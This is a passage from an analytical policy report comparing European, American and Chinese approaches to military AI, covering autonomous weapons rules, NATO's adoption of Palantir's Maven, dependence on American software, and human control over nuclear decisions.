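Countries that lose patience could write a treaty outside the convention, as others did for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. They wouldn't need Russia's consent, and they could restore the language on predictability and traceability. Singapore objects that a treaty without the states most capable of building these weapons would hardly be effective. A treaty can still influence outsiders by making a weapon disreputable or harder to sell, but that influence takes years and may fade when members feel threatened. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have recently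 left the treaty against anti-personnel mines because of Russia. They would be unlikely to give up a drone that Russia keeps, unless the treaty allowed it to go on working when the link fails.

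## How does Europe differ from the United States, and what does reliance on American AI cost it?

In Geneva, the United States opposed the binding rules on autonomous weapons that France and Germany were ready to negotiate. The two sides' existing rules on human involvement in an attack are closer than this disagreement suggests. They differ more over how fast to bring AI into service. Europeans also have the problem that much of the best software is American.

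### Everyone says "appropriate"

The American rule is in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, last revised in January 2023. The directive requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares this with allied wording. Britain asks for "appropriate human oversight", and NATO's principles for military AI call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

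Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the directive never explains what level is appropriate or who decides. The complaint applies equally to the British and NATO texts. Only Germany's demand that people make life-and-death decisions is firmer.

The directive is narrower than NATO's principles, which cover military AI in general and which the United States also agreed to. The directive excludes cyber capabilities and any system that is not a weapon, so a program that recommends targets but can't fire at them seems to fall outside it.

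It is unclear whether the 2023 wording still stands. In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending. The Senate Armed Services Committee has endorsed a draft defence bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. If Congress passed it, a defence secretary could no longer drop the requirement by signing a new directive.

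American practice may be moving away from the European texts faster than official American wording is. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine but did not publish it. Bloomberg obtained the document, and NDTV ran Bloomberg's report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter on the future describes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would replace the current practice of having a person start each action.

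In the Baltic crisis, that change would matter most when an officer did nothing. Today, if a program suggests firing at a Russian radar while the officer is on the telephone, no missile is launched. If the program could start the attack and the officer could only stop it, the program might fire before the call ended, at a radar that also warns Moscow of nuclear attack.

The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The chapter describes a possible future, not current orders. It calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not provide any.

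### What Washington has ordered

The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the defence department, issued its AI strategy on 9 January. It says "Speed wins" and tells staff to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", where alignment means how closely a system does what people intend.

The strategy requires the armed forces to start using the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and makes meeting that deadline a main criterion for buying them. New contracts must permit "any lawful use", so that a supplier can't forbid a use the law allows. A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly may waive any requirement not set by statute.

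The strategy does not mention human judgement over the use of force. On a literal reading, the board's power would extend to Directive 3000.09, which is department policy and not law. Nothing suggests that anyone plans to use the power this way, but the possibility is a good argument for the Senate's draft.

The strategy also starts seven projects. Agent Network would use AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves) in everything from planning a campaign to striking a target. Another, Project Grant, would move deterrence "from static postures and speculation to dynamic pressure with interpretable results". That sounds closer to the Russian idea of restraining an adversary in advance than to a threat carried out only after an attack, but the strategy contains no other details about the project, so firm conclusions would be premature.

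The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, orders the update to the directive. It also demands faster adoption, and Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) calls it a decisive shift from putting governance first to putting speed first. But the memorandum is more careful than the January strategy, as it requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and orders standard methods for testing them.

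Its definition of "controllability" is weak because it requires only that people can monitor a system's operation and results and take corrective action as needed. That would arguably cover a drone whose operator learns of a mistake from the damage it caused and corrects the next flight.

### Has Washington abandoned what it agreed with NATO?

*Europeanising NATO*, a 2026 brief from the International Centre for Defence and Security in Tallinn, argues that the United States has "cast aside many of the concerns that underpinned NATO's AI Strategy". Eglit, Jermalavičius and Põder think competition with China drove the change. They write that Europeans had assumed American policy would follow the allies' shared principles, and that the weapons they bought from America would therefore comply too.

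One way to test this is to look for NATO's six principles in the two American documents.

| NATO principle | Presidential memorandum, June 2026 | Pentagon strategy, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | Systems must operate within the law | Contracts must allow any lawful use |
| Responsibility and accountability | Commanders answer for protecting civil liberties | Each project has one accountable leader |
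| Explainability and traceability | Absent | Not required of AI systems in general |
| Reliability | Required, with testing | Testing is an area in which to remove "blockers" |
| Governability | Systems must be steerable and controllable | Absent |
| Bias mitigation | Bans "ideological bias" only | Bans ideological "tuning" only |

The Tallinn brief is largely right about the January strategy. It is less convincing about the memorandum, which keeps most of the principles in some form. The clearest loss in both documents is explainability and traceability, which would help an investigator find out why a program chose an ambulance as a target. Both documents also cover only political bias, although a program that mistakes farmers for soldiers is biased too.

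Omitting a principle from these documents doesn't repeal it. The United States has not withdrawn from NATO's principles, and older Pentagon guidance may still contain them, although the strategy requires officials to bring that guidance into line with it. But Washington declined to endorse the declaration at the 2026 summit on responsible military AI, which adds a little support to the brief's argument.

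Europeans also want speed. NATO's transformation command, which a French admiral leads, told the alliance's 2026 summit of the need to deliver military effects "faster and at scale" (NATO, *Building Operational Advantage*, 2026). The Tallinn brief also calls for European armies to speed up their use of AI. Estonia would be among the first to suffer if they were late, so Estonians have reason to see slow adoption as a safety risk too. The brief objects to treating speed as an end in itself, and the January strategy can fairly be read as doing so.

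### Nuclear weapons

American policy still requires human control over nuclear use. The Trump administration repeated the joint pledge with Britain and France in October 2025. Neither the January strategy nor the presidential memorandum withdraws the pledge or mentions nuclear weapons, but both provide for classified annexes, so outsiders can't infer much from the omission.

The American analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp told War on the Rocks (2026) that nuclear AI is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. The department is concentrating its AI work on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Some nuclear work continues, such as protecting command networks against intruders, one of the safer uses.

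The American commander who called AI "integral" to his nuclear forces' mission doesn't contradict Scharre and Depp, because a large department can use AI to sort data every day without making nuclear AI a priority. Scharre and Depp are also outsiders, and they describe the department's priorities more than the nuclear systems it has.

If they are right, Europeans have more to fear from American AI in conventional war. The Pentagon used it for intelligence and planning against Iran in 2026. In a European war, the same kinds of tools would be applied to Russian radars and launchers, some of which have nuclear roles.

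### NATO buys Maven

NATO has already brought one of these tools, Maven, into its headquarters. Maven began as a Pentagon project in 2017. Google, the original contractor, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and in 2024 the US Army signed a five-year, $480 million contract for the system, according to AFCEA (2026), an association for military communications specialists.

NATO finalised its own contract with Palantir on 25 March 2025, six months after setting out what it needed. The alliance called this one of the fastest purchases in its history, according to DefenseScoop. Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025) noted that the deal came during quarrels over tariffs and Ukraine.

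NATO needed a better way to share sensor data. According to ECFR's *NATO's digital arsenal* (2026), its standard data link, Link 16, dates from a time when computers could not have handled raw sensor data. It carries only finished tracks, so a radar that receives a faint echo and can't identify it discards the echo as clutter. A second radar may discard an equally faint echo from the same aircraft. Software that pools the raw data from both radars could find the aircraft. Modern command software is generally meant to do this, but how well NATO's version of Maven does it is not public.

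The system spread quickly. In March 2026 Vice Admiral James Morley, deputy commander of a NATO headquarters that was about to receive it, told Janes (2026) that "we are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us". On 22 June it reached what NATO (2026) calls full technical operational capability, and it is also cleared to run on the alliance's classified network. The milestone means that the software met the headquarters' requirements, but it doesn't show whether staff had learned in those three months what the system can do, or whether they know when to distrust its output.

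NATO also used Maven in the exercise Steadfast Deterrence 2026 to automate part of the script and the opposing forces' responses. This saves work, but Zatsepina's warning about Western assumptions applies to exercises as well as to crises. If the simulated Russian responses follow a Western general's reasoning, officers will practise against moves that Russia is unlikely to make.

Admiral Pierre Vandier, the French head of the transformation command, said in May 2026 that he knew of no real competitor to Palantir. Adevărul's *Europa, în genunchi în fața gigantului Palantir* reports on his interview with Politico, in which he distinguished three worries that Europeans tend to confuse: reliance on a single supplier, reliance on infrastructure outside Europe, and control over data.

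NATO says Palantir's Maven platform can run any AI model, including those from France's Mistral and America's Meta. If Washington blocked an American model, staff could switch to Mistral's, perhaps with worse results. Replacing the platform itself would be much harder, because NATO would have to reconnect its command systems and retrain its staff. Even if NATO owned all its data, it might be unable to use it quickly without Palantir's software.

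### Ways to lose access

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, an American AI company, to block non-Americans from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on national security grounds. Anthropic shut the models down worldwide. The European Commission replied that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", The Decoder reported in *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Washington later lifted the restriction. NATO did not name Anthropic among Maven's model suppliers, so there is no sign that the order affected its headquarters. But the order showed that Washington could cut off allies overnight, even when the company and its customers had no dispute.

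Palantir denies that Maven has a "kill switch". Its international chief, Louis Mosley, told Reuters in October that customers have full operational control and can run the software without the company's staff. Palantir has a commercial interest in saying this, though it may well be true. But without updates, the software will gradually fall behind new Russian jamming and new types of missile, and intruders will eventually find unrepaired security holes.

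The presidential memorandum orders officials to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can disable an AI system American forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. European governments want the same protection, but they also need it against the American government, and a contract with Palantir cannot provide that.

The best precedent is the European-made Storm Shadow and SCALP cruise missiles that Britain and France gave Ukraine. Kyiv initially could not use them against targets inside Russia's recognised borders. ECFR explains that the mission-planning software and data came under American arms-export rules, so Washington had to agree. A European government that threatened to answer an invasion by striking bases in Russia with such a missile would also need Washington's agreement, and Moscow would take the threat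 less seriously if it thought Washington would refuse.

Washington also suspended intelligence and military assistance to Ukraine for a time in March 2025. Private companies can have a similar effect. According to CNA's *Europe hunts for Palantir alternatives as militaries seek to limit US dependence*, Ukraine reported disruptions to its SpaceX satellite service along the entire front line in November 2026, and Ukrainian units lost their links. The article does not say who or what caused the disruptions.

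### Software that allies can't inspect

An altered program may be worse than a missing one because its users may not notice the change. ECFR gives the example of the Government Reference Architecture, American software that lets drones from different makers run on a common base. Washington describes it as open source, but the US Air Force manages updates and distribution, and European manufacturers say they can't see the code for substantial parts of it.

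An army that can't read a program's code can't verify what the program does on its drones. It may not know, for example, whether an update has changed which vehicles the drones treat as launchers. ECFR's evidence comes from developers at two drone makers, who would gain if Europe bought European software. Washington could still easily answer their complaint by showing allied governments the code.

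Besides reading the code, governments would need to test each new version of a machine-learning system on their own data, because nobody can read a trained model line by line. They could, for instance, include pictures of ambulances and school buses in the tests and compare the results with the previous version's.

That takes time, which American policy aims to save. Suppose a supplier releases a new model every 90 days. American headquarters adopt each one after 30 days, while a European army needs 180 days to test it. The Europeans will be two versions behind the Americans two-thirds of the time and one version behind the rest. Two allied staffs could then look at the same Russian ships and get different warnings. Running a single version across NATO would avoid this, but either the other allies would have to match the Americans' pace or the Americans would have to slow down.

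### When one headquarters checks and another doesn't

National rules can slow a joint operation even if everyone has the same software. Suppose an American headquarters sends a European one 120 proposed targets an hour, and European rules require an officer to spend five minutes on each. Reviewing one hour's targets would then take ten hours of officer time. Four officers on duty could review 48 targets in an hour, leaving 72 waiting.

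They could hire more officers, check only the targets near civilians or nuclear sites, or approve the rest unread. Approving them unread would maintain the pace but make the European rule a formality. Checking the risky targets first seems most sensible, but the program would have to mark them reliably, which is harder because Russia conceals some of its nuclear sites.

Buying European software won't solve this problem and may make it worse. Lieutenant General Christian Freuding, Germany's army chief, told a Berlin conference in November that "we always fight in alliances", so different platforms have to work together. GLOBSEC's *AI and Allied Defence* argues that the main danger is "unmanaged decoupling", in which NATO builds for shared operations, the EU builds for independence, and nobody checks that the results are compatible.

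### What Moscow might conclude

Dependence weakens deterrence only if Russian planners think they could benefit from it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a planner gives the Baltic landing an 80 per cent chance of failing if the defenders have their American software, and 50 per cent if they lose it. He also thinks there is a one-in-four chance that they will lose it because Washington stays out of the war. A European system that supplied four-fifths of the American software's benefit would put the landing's chance of failing at 74 per cent, whatever Washington did.

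| Defenders' software | Landing fails if American software stays on | Landing fails if it goes | Planner's overall estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| American only | 80% | 50% | 72.5% |
| European only | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| American, with European backup | 80% | 74% | 78.5% |

The weaker European system deters slightly better than the American one here because the planner doubts that Washington will keep the software available. If he put the chance of losing it below 20 per cent, the American system would deter better. Having a backup deters better than relying on either system alone, but the defenders must pay for two systems and train people on each. Kunertova advises NATO to keep secondary systems and rehearse with them, since a backup that nobody has practised on may not be much use on the first day of a war.

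The table leaves out the larger loss. If Washington stayed out, the defenders would also lack American aircraft, satellites and troops, and the quality of their software might hardly matter. Shared American software also has some deterrent value, because it helps allied and American forces fight together if Washington does join in, which is presumably what Moscow fears most.

### Building it in Europe

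Several governments are now trying to replace Palantir or avoid buying from it. CNA's article, a Reuters report of 16 November, sets out their plans:

- France is developing a platform called Arcadia with several suppliers, and wants a version ready for the field by mid-2027.
- Germany has a shortlist without Palantir on it. A person familiar with the matter expected the options to deliver about 80 per cent of what is needed within a year.
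- The Netherlands uses some Palantir software and wants a European alternative within two years.
- Britain is going the other way, having signed a three-year agreement with Palantir in 2025.

NATO officials have warned that Russia may be able to attack allied territory on a large scale as early as 2029. If the projects stay on schedule, armies would have a year or two before then to learn the new systems. Military software is often late, and a two-year delay would leave them no time to do so. Keeping Maven until a replacement works would cost more, but abandoning it early would leave armies without a working system, which the replacement is supposed to prevent.

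The list already shows duplication. The Dutch arms procurement minister, Derk Boswijk, said that Europe has plenty of knowledge but that it is "very fragmented". Three national platforms could cost three times as much to develop and still be unable to exchange raw data. But having several suppliers would keep Europe from replacing its dependence on one American company with dependence on one French or German company.

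Ukraine, a much poorer country than Germany, has built such a system. Its own command software, Delta, links sensors and weapons across all its forces, and ECFR thinks commentators underestimate Delta when they credit the country's battlefield progress in 2026 to certain drones. But Ukraine has also made wide use of Maven, so its experience is better evidence for having both than for doing without the Americans. Ukraine also built Delta under wartime pressure that no EU government faces.

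Advanced language models would be harder to replace than the platform. Semafor's *White House’s Anthropic block set to dominate G7* put Mistral's expected valuation at about $23 billion, roughly a fortieth of Anthropic's. Researchers quoted by The Decoder disagree about what to do. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich wants an "Airbus moment", with joint investment in models, chips and computing. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute doubts that Europe can compete. He would secure access through contracts tied to data-centre investments and backed by trade threats.

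Röttger is probably right that Europe cannot match the best American models soon. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen says Mistral has fallen far behind, and that Europe lacks the large data centres and power supply it would need. But a contract would not have stopped the June order, which came from the American government, not Anthropic. Europe would have to rely mainly on the trade threats, and a European government that needs American troops may hesitate to carry them out.

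Most of the tasks in the Baltic crisis don't need the best model. A narrow image classifier can count ships, and a modest language model can translate intercepted messages. Europe could run open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, on its own computers. Nobody can withdraw a file that an army already has, although Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warns against counting on companies to keep releasing new models. The computers would still contain many foreign chips, but chips already installed would keep working if sales were banned.

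ECFR proposes an architecture for the platform whose code all participating governments can inspect, and a multinational authority to certify and distribute it. If Washington refused, the EU would build its own with Britain, Canada, Norway and Ukraine. ECFR says this would be expensive but that losing control might cost more, and it gives no figures for either. Opening the interfaces between systems first would be cheaper and would let armies replace one supplier at a time. Vandier says NATO is already trying to do this.

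## How does Europe differ from China?

China promises never to use nuclear weapons first, a promise France and Britain refuse to make. China has repeated it since its first nuclear test in 1964, along with a promise not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against states that have none. France could fire its single warning strike at an attacker that had used only conventional weapons, and Britain is deliberately vague about when it would use its nuclear weapons.

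China's stated policy is more restrained than that of either European power, but nobody can verify what a leader will do in a crisis. The best outside evidence that China would keep its promise was that it stored most of its warheads away from its missiles. In 2025, the Pentagon reported that China had probably loaded more than 100 long-range missiles into new silos. If that is correct, the evidence is now weaker.

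China's arsenal matters to Europeans mainly because it affects American planning. American planners now have to prepare for Russia, China and North Korea at once, and Ellison and colleagues expect this to leave fewer American nuclear forces for Europe.

### Why China wants more warning

A country that won't use nuclear weapons first has to be sure it can retaliate after an attack. China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each believed to have more than 5,000, according to The Brandon Sun's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). China's arsenal is probably larger than Britain's and France's combined, but most of its missiles are on land, and its submarines are noisier than European ones and have to pass American and Japanese sensors to reach the open Pacific.

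China fears what strategists call damage limitation, in which an attacker destroys most of an enemy's missiles, disrupts the orders to fire the rest and shoots down any that are launched. Suppose, with invented numbers, that China has 200 missiles with one warhead each. An American strike destroys 90 per cent, and missile defences stop ten of the remaining 20. Ten warheads get through, which should deter almost anyone. If AI helps the attacker find more launchers and the strike destroys 95 per cent, only ten missiles remain and the defences can stop them all.

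AI could help China hide its launchers, or detect an attack early enough to fire before the warheads land. Chinese officials have said very little about either. In a December 2021 position paper, the government asked states to keep weapons under human control and not to seek absolute military advantage through AI, but gave no details about its own nuclear systems.

Chinese specialists have written more. In 2018 the analyst Lora Saalman argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that they worried less about false alarms than about failing to detect a real attack. Saltini found in a 2023 study that China, like the other four nuclear powers recognised by the NPT, saw value in AI for detecting threats early and supporting decisions. She relied on reviews of published writing and confidential workshops with experts, so her finding reflects the interests of Chinese specialists and doesn't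 show which systems the armed forces have installed.

The Pentagon infers from China's new satellites, radars and silos that China is preparing to launch on warning, which the Pentagon calls "early warning counterstrike". If the Pentagon is right, China is joining Russia and the United States among the states with the least time to check an alarm. Beijing could argue that launching on warning keeps its promise not to use nuclear weapons first, because the enemy would already have fired. But if the alarm were false, China would have broken that promise.

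Fear of missing an attack also affects how a government might set its software. In the earlier example, a satellite alarm had a 9 per cent chance of being real. Suppose China made the same program more sensitive, so that it detected 99.9 per cent of attacks instead of 99 but raised ten times as many false alarms. The chance that an alarm was real would fall to about 1 per cent. A Chinese leader who expected to lose his silos might accept the extra false alarms, but a British prime minister with a hidden submarine has little reason to do so.

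### The sentence of November 2024

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also called for developing military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner", which echoes China's 2021 paper. Scharre and Depp told War on the Rocks that China's agreement was a valuable first step.

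The sentence commits the two governments to little because, unlike the Western promise of 2022, it covers only the decision itself. China could still let a program determine that an attack was under way, choose a response and, once a leader approved it, send out the order. The two governments did not define human control or provide any way to check it, and the statement is not legally binding. It leaves out the parts of the Western promise that matter most for AI, although Ellison and colleagues describe it as building on that promise.

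Beijing also gave up little by agreeing to the sentence. China's Communist Party insists on controlling the armed forces, and nothing suggests that it wanted to hand its most important military decision to a machine. Saltini had found a year earlier that all five nuclear powers supported keeping "humans-in-the-loop", though it was unclear how far they meant the same thing. Lima was new because China's leader stated this support publicly, together with an adversary.

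China may have gone further since. On 20 November 2026, after President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That would extend the 2024 sentence to conventional war.

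The Chinese account is vaguer. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (Global Times, 2026) reports Xi's view that AI should always remain under human control but does not mention its military use. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

| | France, Britain and the US, 2022 | US and China, 2024 | US and China, 2026, according to Bessent |
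|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing a possible attack | Covered if "critical" | Not covered | Unclear |
| Deciding on nuclear use | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Carrying out the order | Covered if "critical" | Not covered | A human must be involved in the launch |
| Conventional attacks | Not covered | General call for prudence | Covered if "major" |

Bessent's version is broader but not clearly stronger. He didn't define a major operation, and a single drone attack on a lorry probably isn't one. "Involved" is also weaker than "in control", since a general who approves an offensive of 10,000 drone strikes has arguably been involved in all of them.

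### What China would ban

China told the Geneva talks in April 2018 that it wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. It did not propose to ban their development. How much the ban would achieve depends on what counts as fully autonomous, and in working papers of 2018 and 2022 China listed five features:

- The weapon can kill.
- No human intervenes or has control at any point while it carries out its task.
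- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills and maims regardless of the conditions or the target.
- It learns by itself and develops in ways that exceed human expectations.

China's ban appears to cover only weapons with all five characteristics. The drone described earlier, which loses its link while searching an enemy coast for missile launchers, clearly has only the first. An officer chose the area and the type of target, the drone ignores vehicles it doesn't recognise as launchers, and its program doesn't change in flight. If it has no timer, nobody can stop it after the jamming starts, which gives it a second characteristic. China's ban would therefore allow the drone even in the busy district, where about half its attacks would hit lorries.

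The draft that France and Germany were ready to negotiate on in 2025 would probably rule out sending the drone over the whole district without a timer, because the attacker could not anticipate and limit the effects. It would still let the drone search a single military site for a limited time.

China can support a ban without giving up any weapon its generals are likely to want. France is open to a similar criticism, since it would ban only weapons outside the chain of command. The larger difference is that France was ready to negotiate rules for the weapons it would not ban.

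China also has a standard for those weapons. Its 2022 paper called autonomous weapons acceptable if they stay under human control, comply with the law of war and can be suspended by people at any time. Under a literal reading, a jammed drone fails that test because nobody can reach it, so it would be neither acceptable nor banned. A strict reading of "at any time" would make China's position tougher than Britain's or France's, while a loose one would leave it far weaker than the 2025 draft.

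### What could Europe and China offer each other?

Ellison and colleagues think European and Chinese experts share enough worries about new technology to start work on arms control. They propose European restraint in military AI, openness about hypersonic missiles, closer nuclear consultation with France and Britain, regular contacts with Beijing, and talks about space.

China has joined the NPT and the bans on chemical and biological weapons, but has stayed outside most other arms control. It has also had an agreement with Russia since 2009 to give notice of ballistic missile launches. It endorsed the declaration of the first REAIM summit on military AI in 2023, but refused to endorse those of 2024 and 2026. It rejects talks on reducing its arsenal together with the United States and Russia because their arsenals are much larger. China tends to accept limits that apply to everyone or constrain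 it little, and to reject those that might preserve an American lead.

Space looks like the easiest place to start. An attack on an early-warning satellite could look like the start of a nuclear war, and the debris would endanger everyone's satellites. Britain, France and Germany have promised not to test missiles that destroy satellites. China, which left a large cloud of debris with such a test in 2007, could make the same promise. Other governments could verify it by tracking debris.

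AI restraint would be much harder to verify. The HCSS study proposes that Europeans limit AI in decisions about the use of force, without waiting for China, to signal that they want to cooperate. Britain and France could publish a list of nuclear tasks they reserve for people, and China could reply by extending its 2024 statement to cover warning and the transmission of orders. But Europeans also have to deter Russia, so it makes sense for them to adopt alone only the limits they would want even if China offered nothing.

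Europeans could explain what their hypersonic missiles are for, and China could disclose which of its own carry nuclear warheads. That would help an adversary interpret a launch, although China may prefer to keep adversaries unsure. Europeans are also badly placed to demand openness about warhead numbers, now that France has stopped publishing its total.

Forward deterrence partly fulfils the proposal for closer consultation with France and Britain. That consultation was supposed to give Europeans a stronger voice in talks with other powers, but China has long criticised American nuclear sharing in Europe and may see the French version as another nuclear alliance.

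China cannot negotiate with Europe as a single party. The EU controls no nuclear weapons, and Britain is not a member. France is enlarging its arsenal, while Austria and Ireland have joined the treaty that bans nuclear weapons. In 2025, Britain and France, unlike China, voted against the UN resolution on AI in nuclear command.

The main obstacle is that Europe has little that China wants. Ellison and colleagues themselves say that China avoids these agreements mainly because it sees Washington as hostile, and secondarily because export controls could hurt its arms industry. No European government can promise American restraint. Even modest European deployments in Asia cause friction, as when Chinese aircraft harassed the Dutch frigate Tromp in the East China Sea in 2024. Washington might also punish Europeans for negotiating separately. These are good reasons to expect little beyond the space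 promise, but regular contacts are still worthwhile because they take few resources.

### Washington and Beijing talk without Europe

In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, while Beijing called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry did not adopt the American wording but said it respected it.

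The US and Chinese governments have not said what counts as an incident. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests one trigger could be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. Both governments would first need rules requiring their own companies to report such events. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution thinks both leaders should hear quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command. Such a channel could help in a false alarm, but only if the officers in the warning centre suspected their software was wrong.

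The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said on 10 November he also expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. After the Shenzhen meeting, Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would contain or when negotiations would take place. Three days before the meeting, Washington had tightened its restrictions on China's remote access to advanced chips.

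Europeans have no announced role in the dialogue or the incident channel. They were also absent on 19 November, when Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The three leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). In January 2022, Britain and France had joined the United States, China and Russia in issuing the same sentence.

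An understanding between the United States and China could still make Europeans safer, since a nuclear war between the two would be a disaster for everyone. But it wouldn't commit Russia, whose software Europeans have most reason to fear. The channel also wouldn't help a European hospital if an American or Chinese AI agent shut down its computers, unless Washington or Beijing chose to pass on the warning. European diplomats could at least use their own contacts in Beijing to ask whether Xi agreed to what Bessent described.
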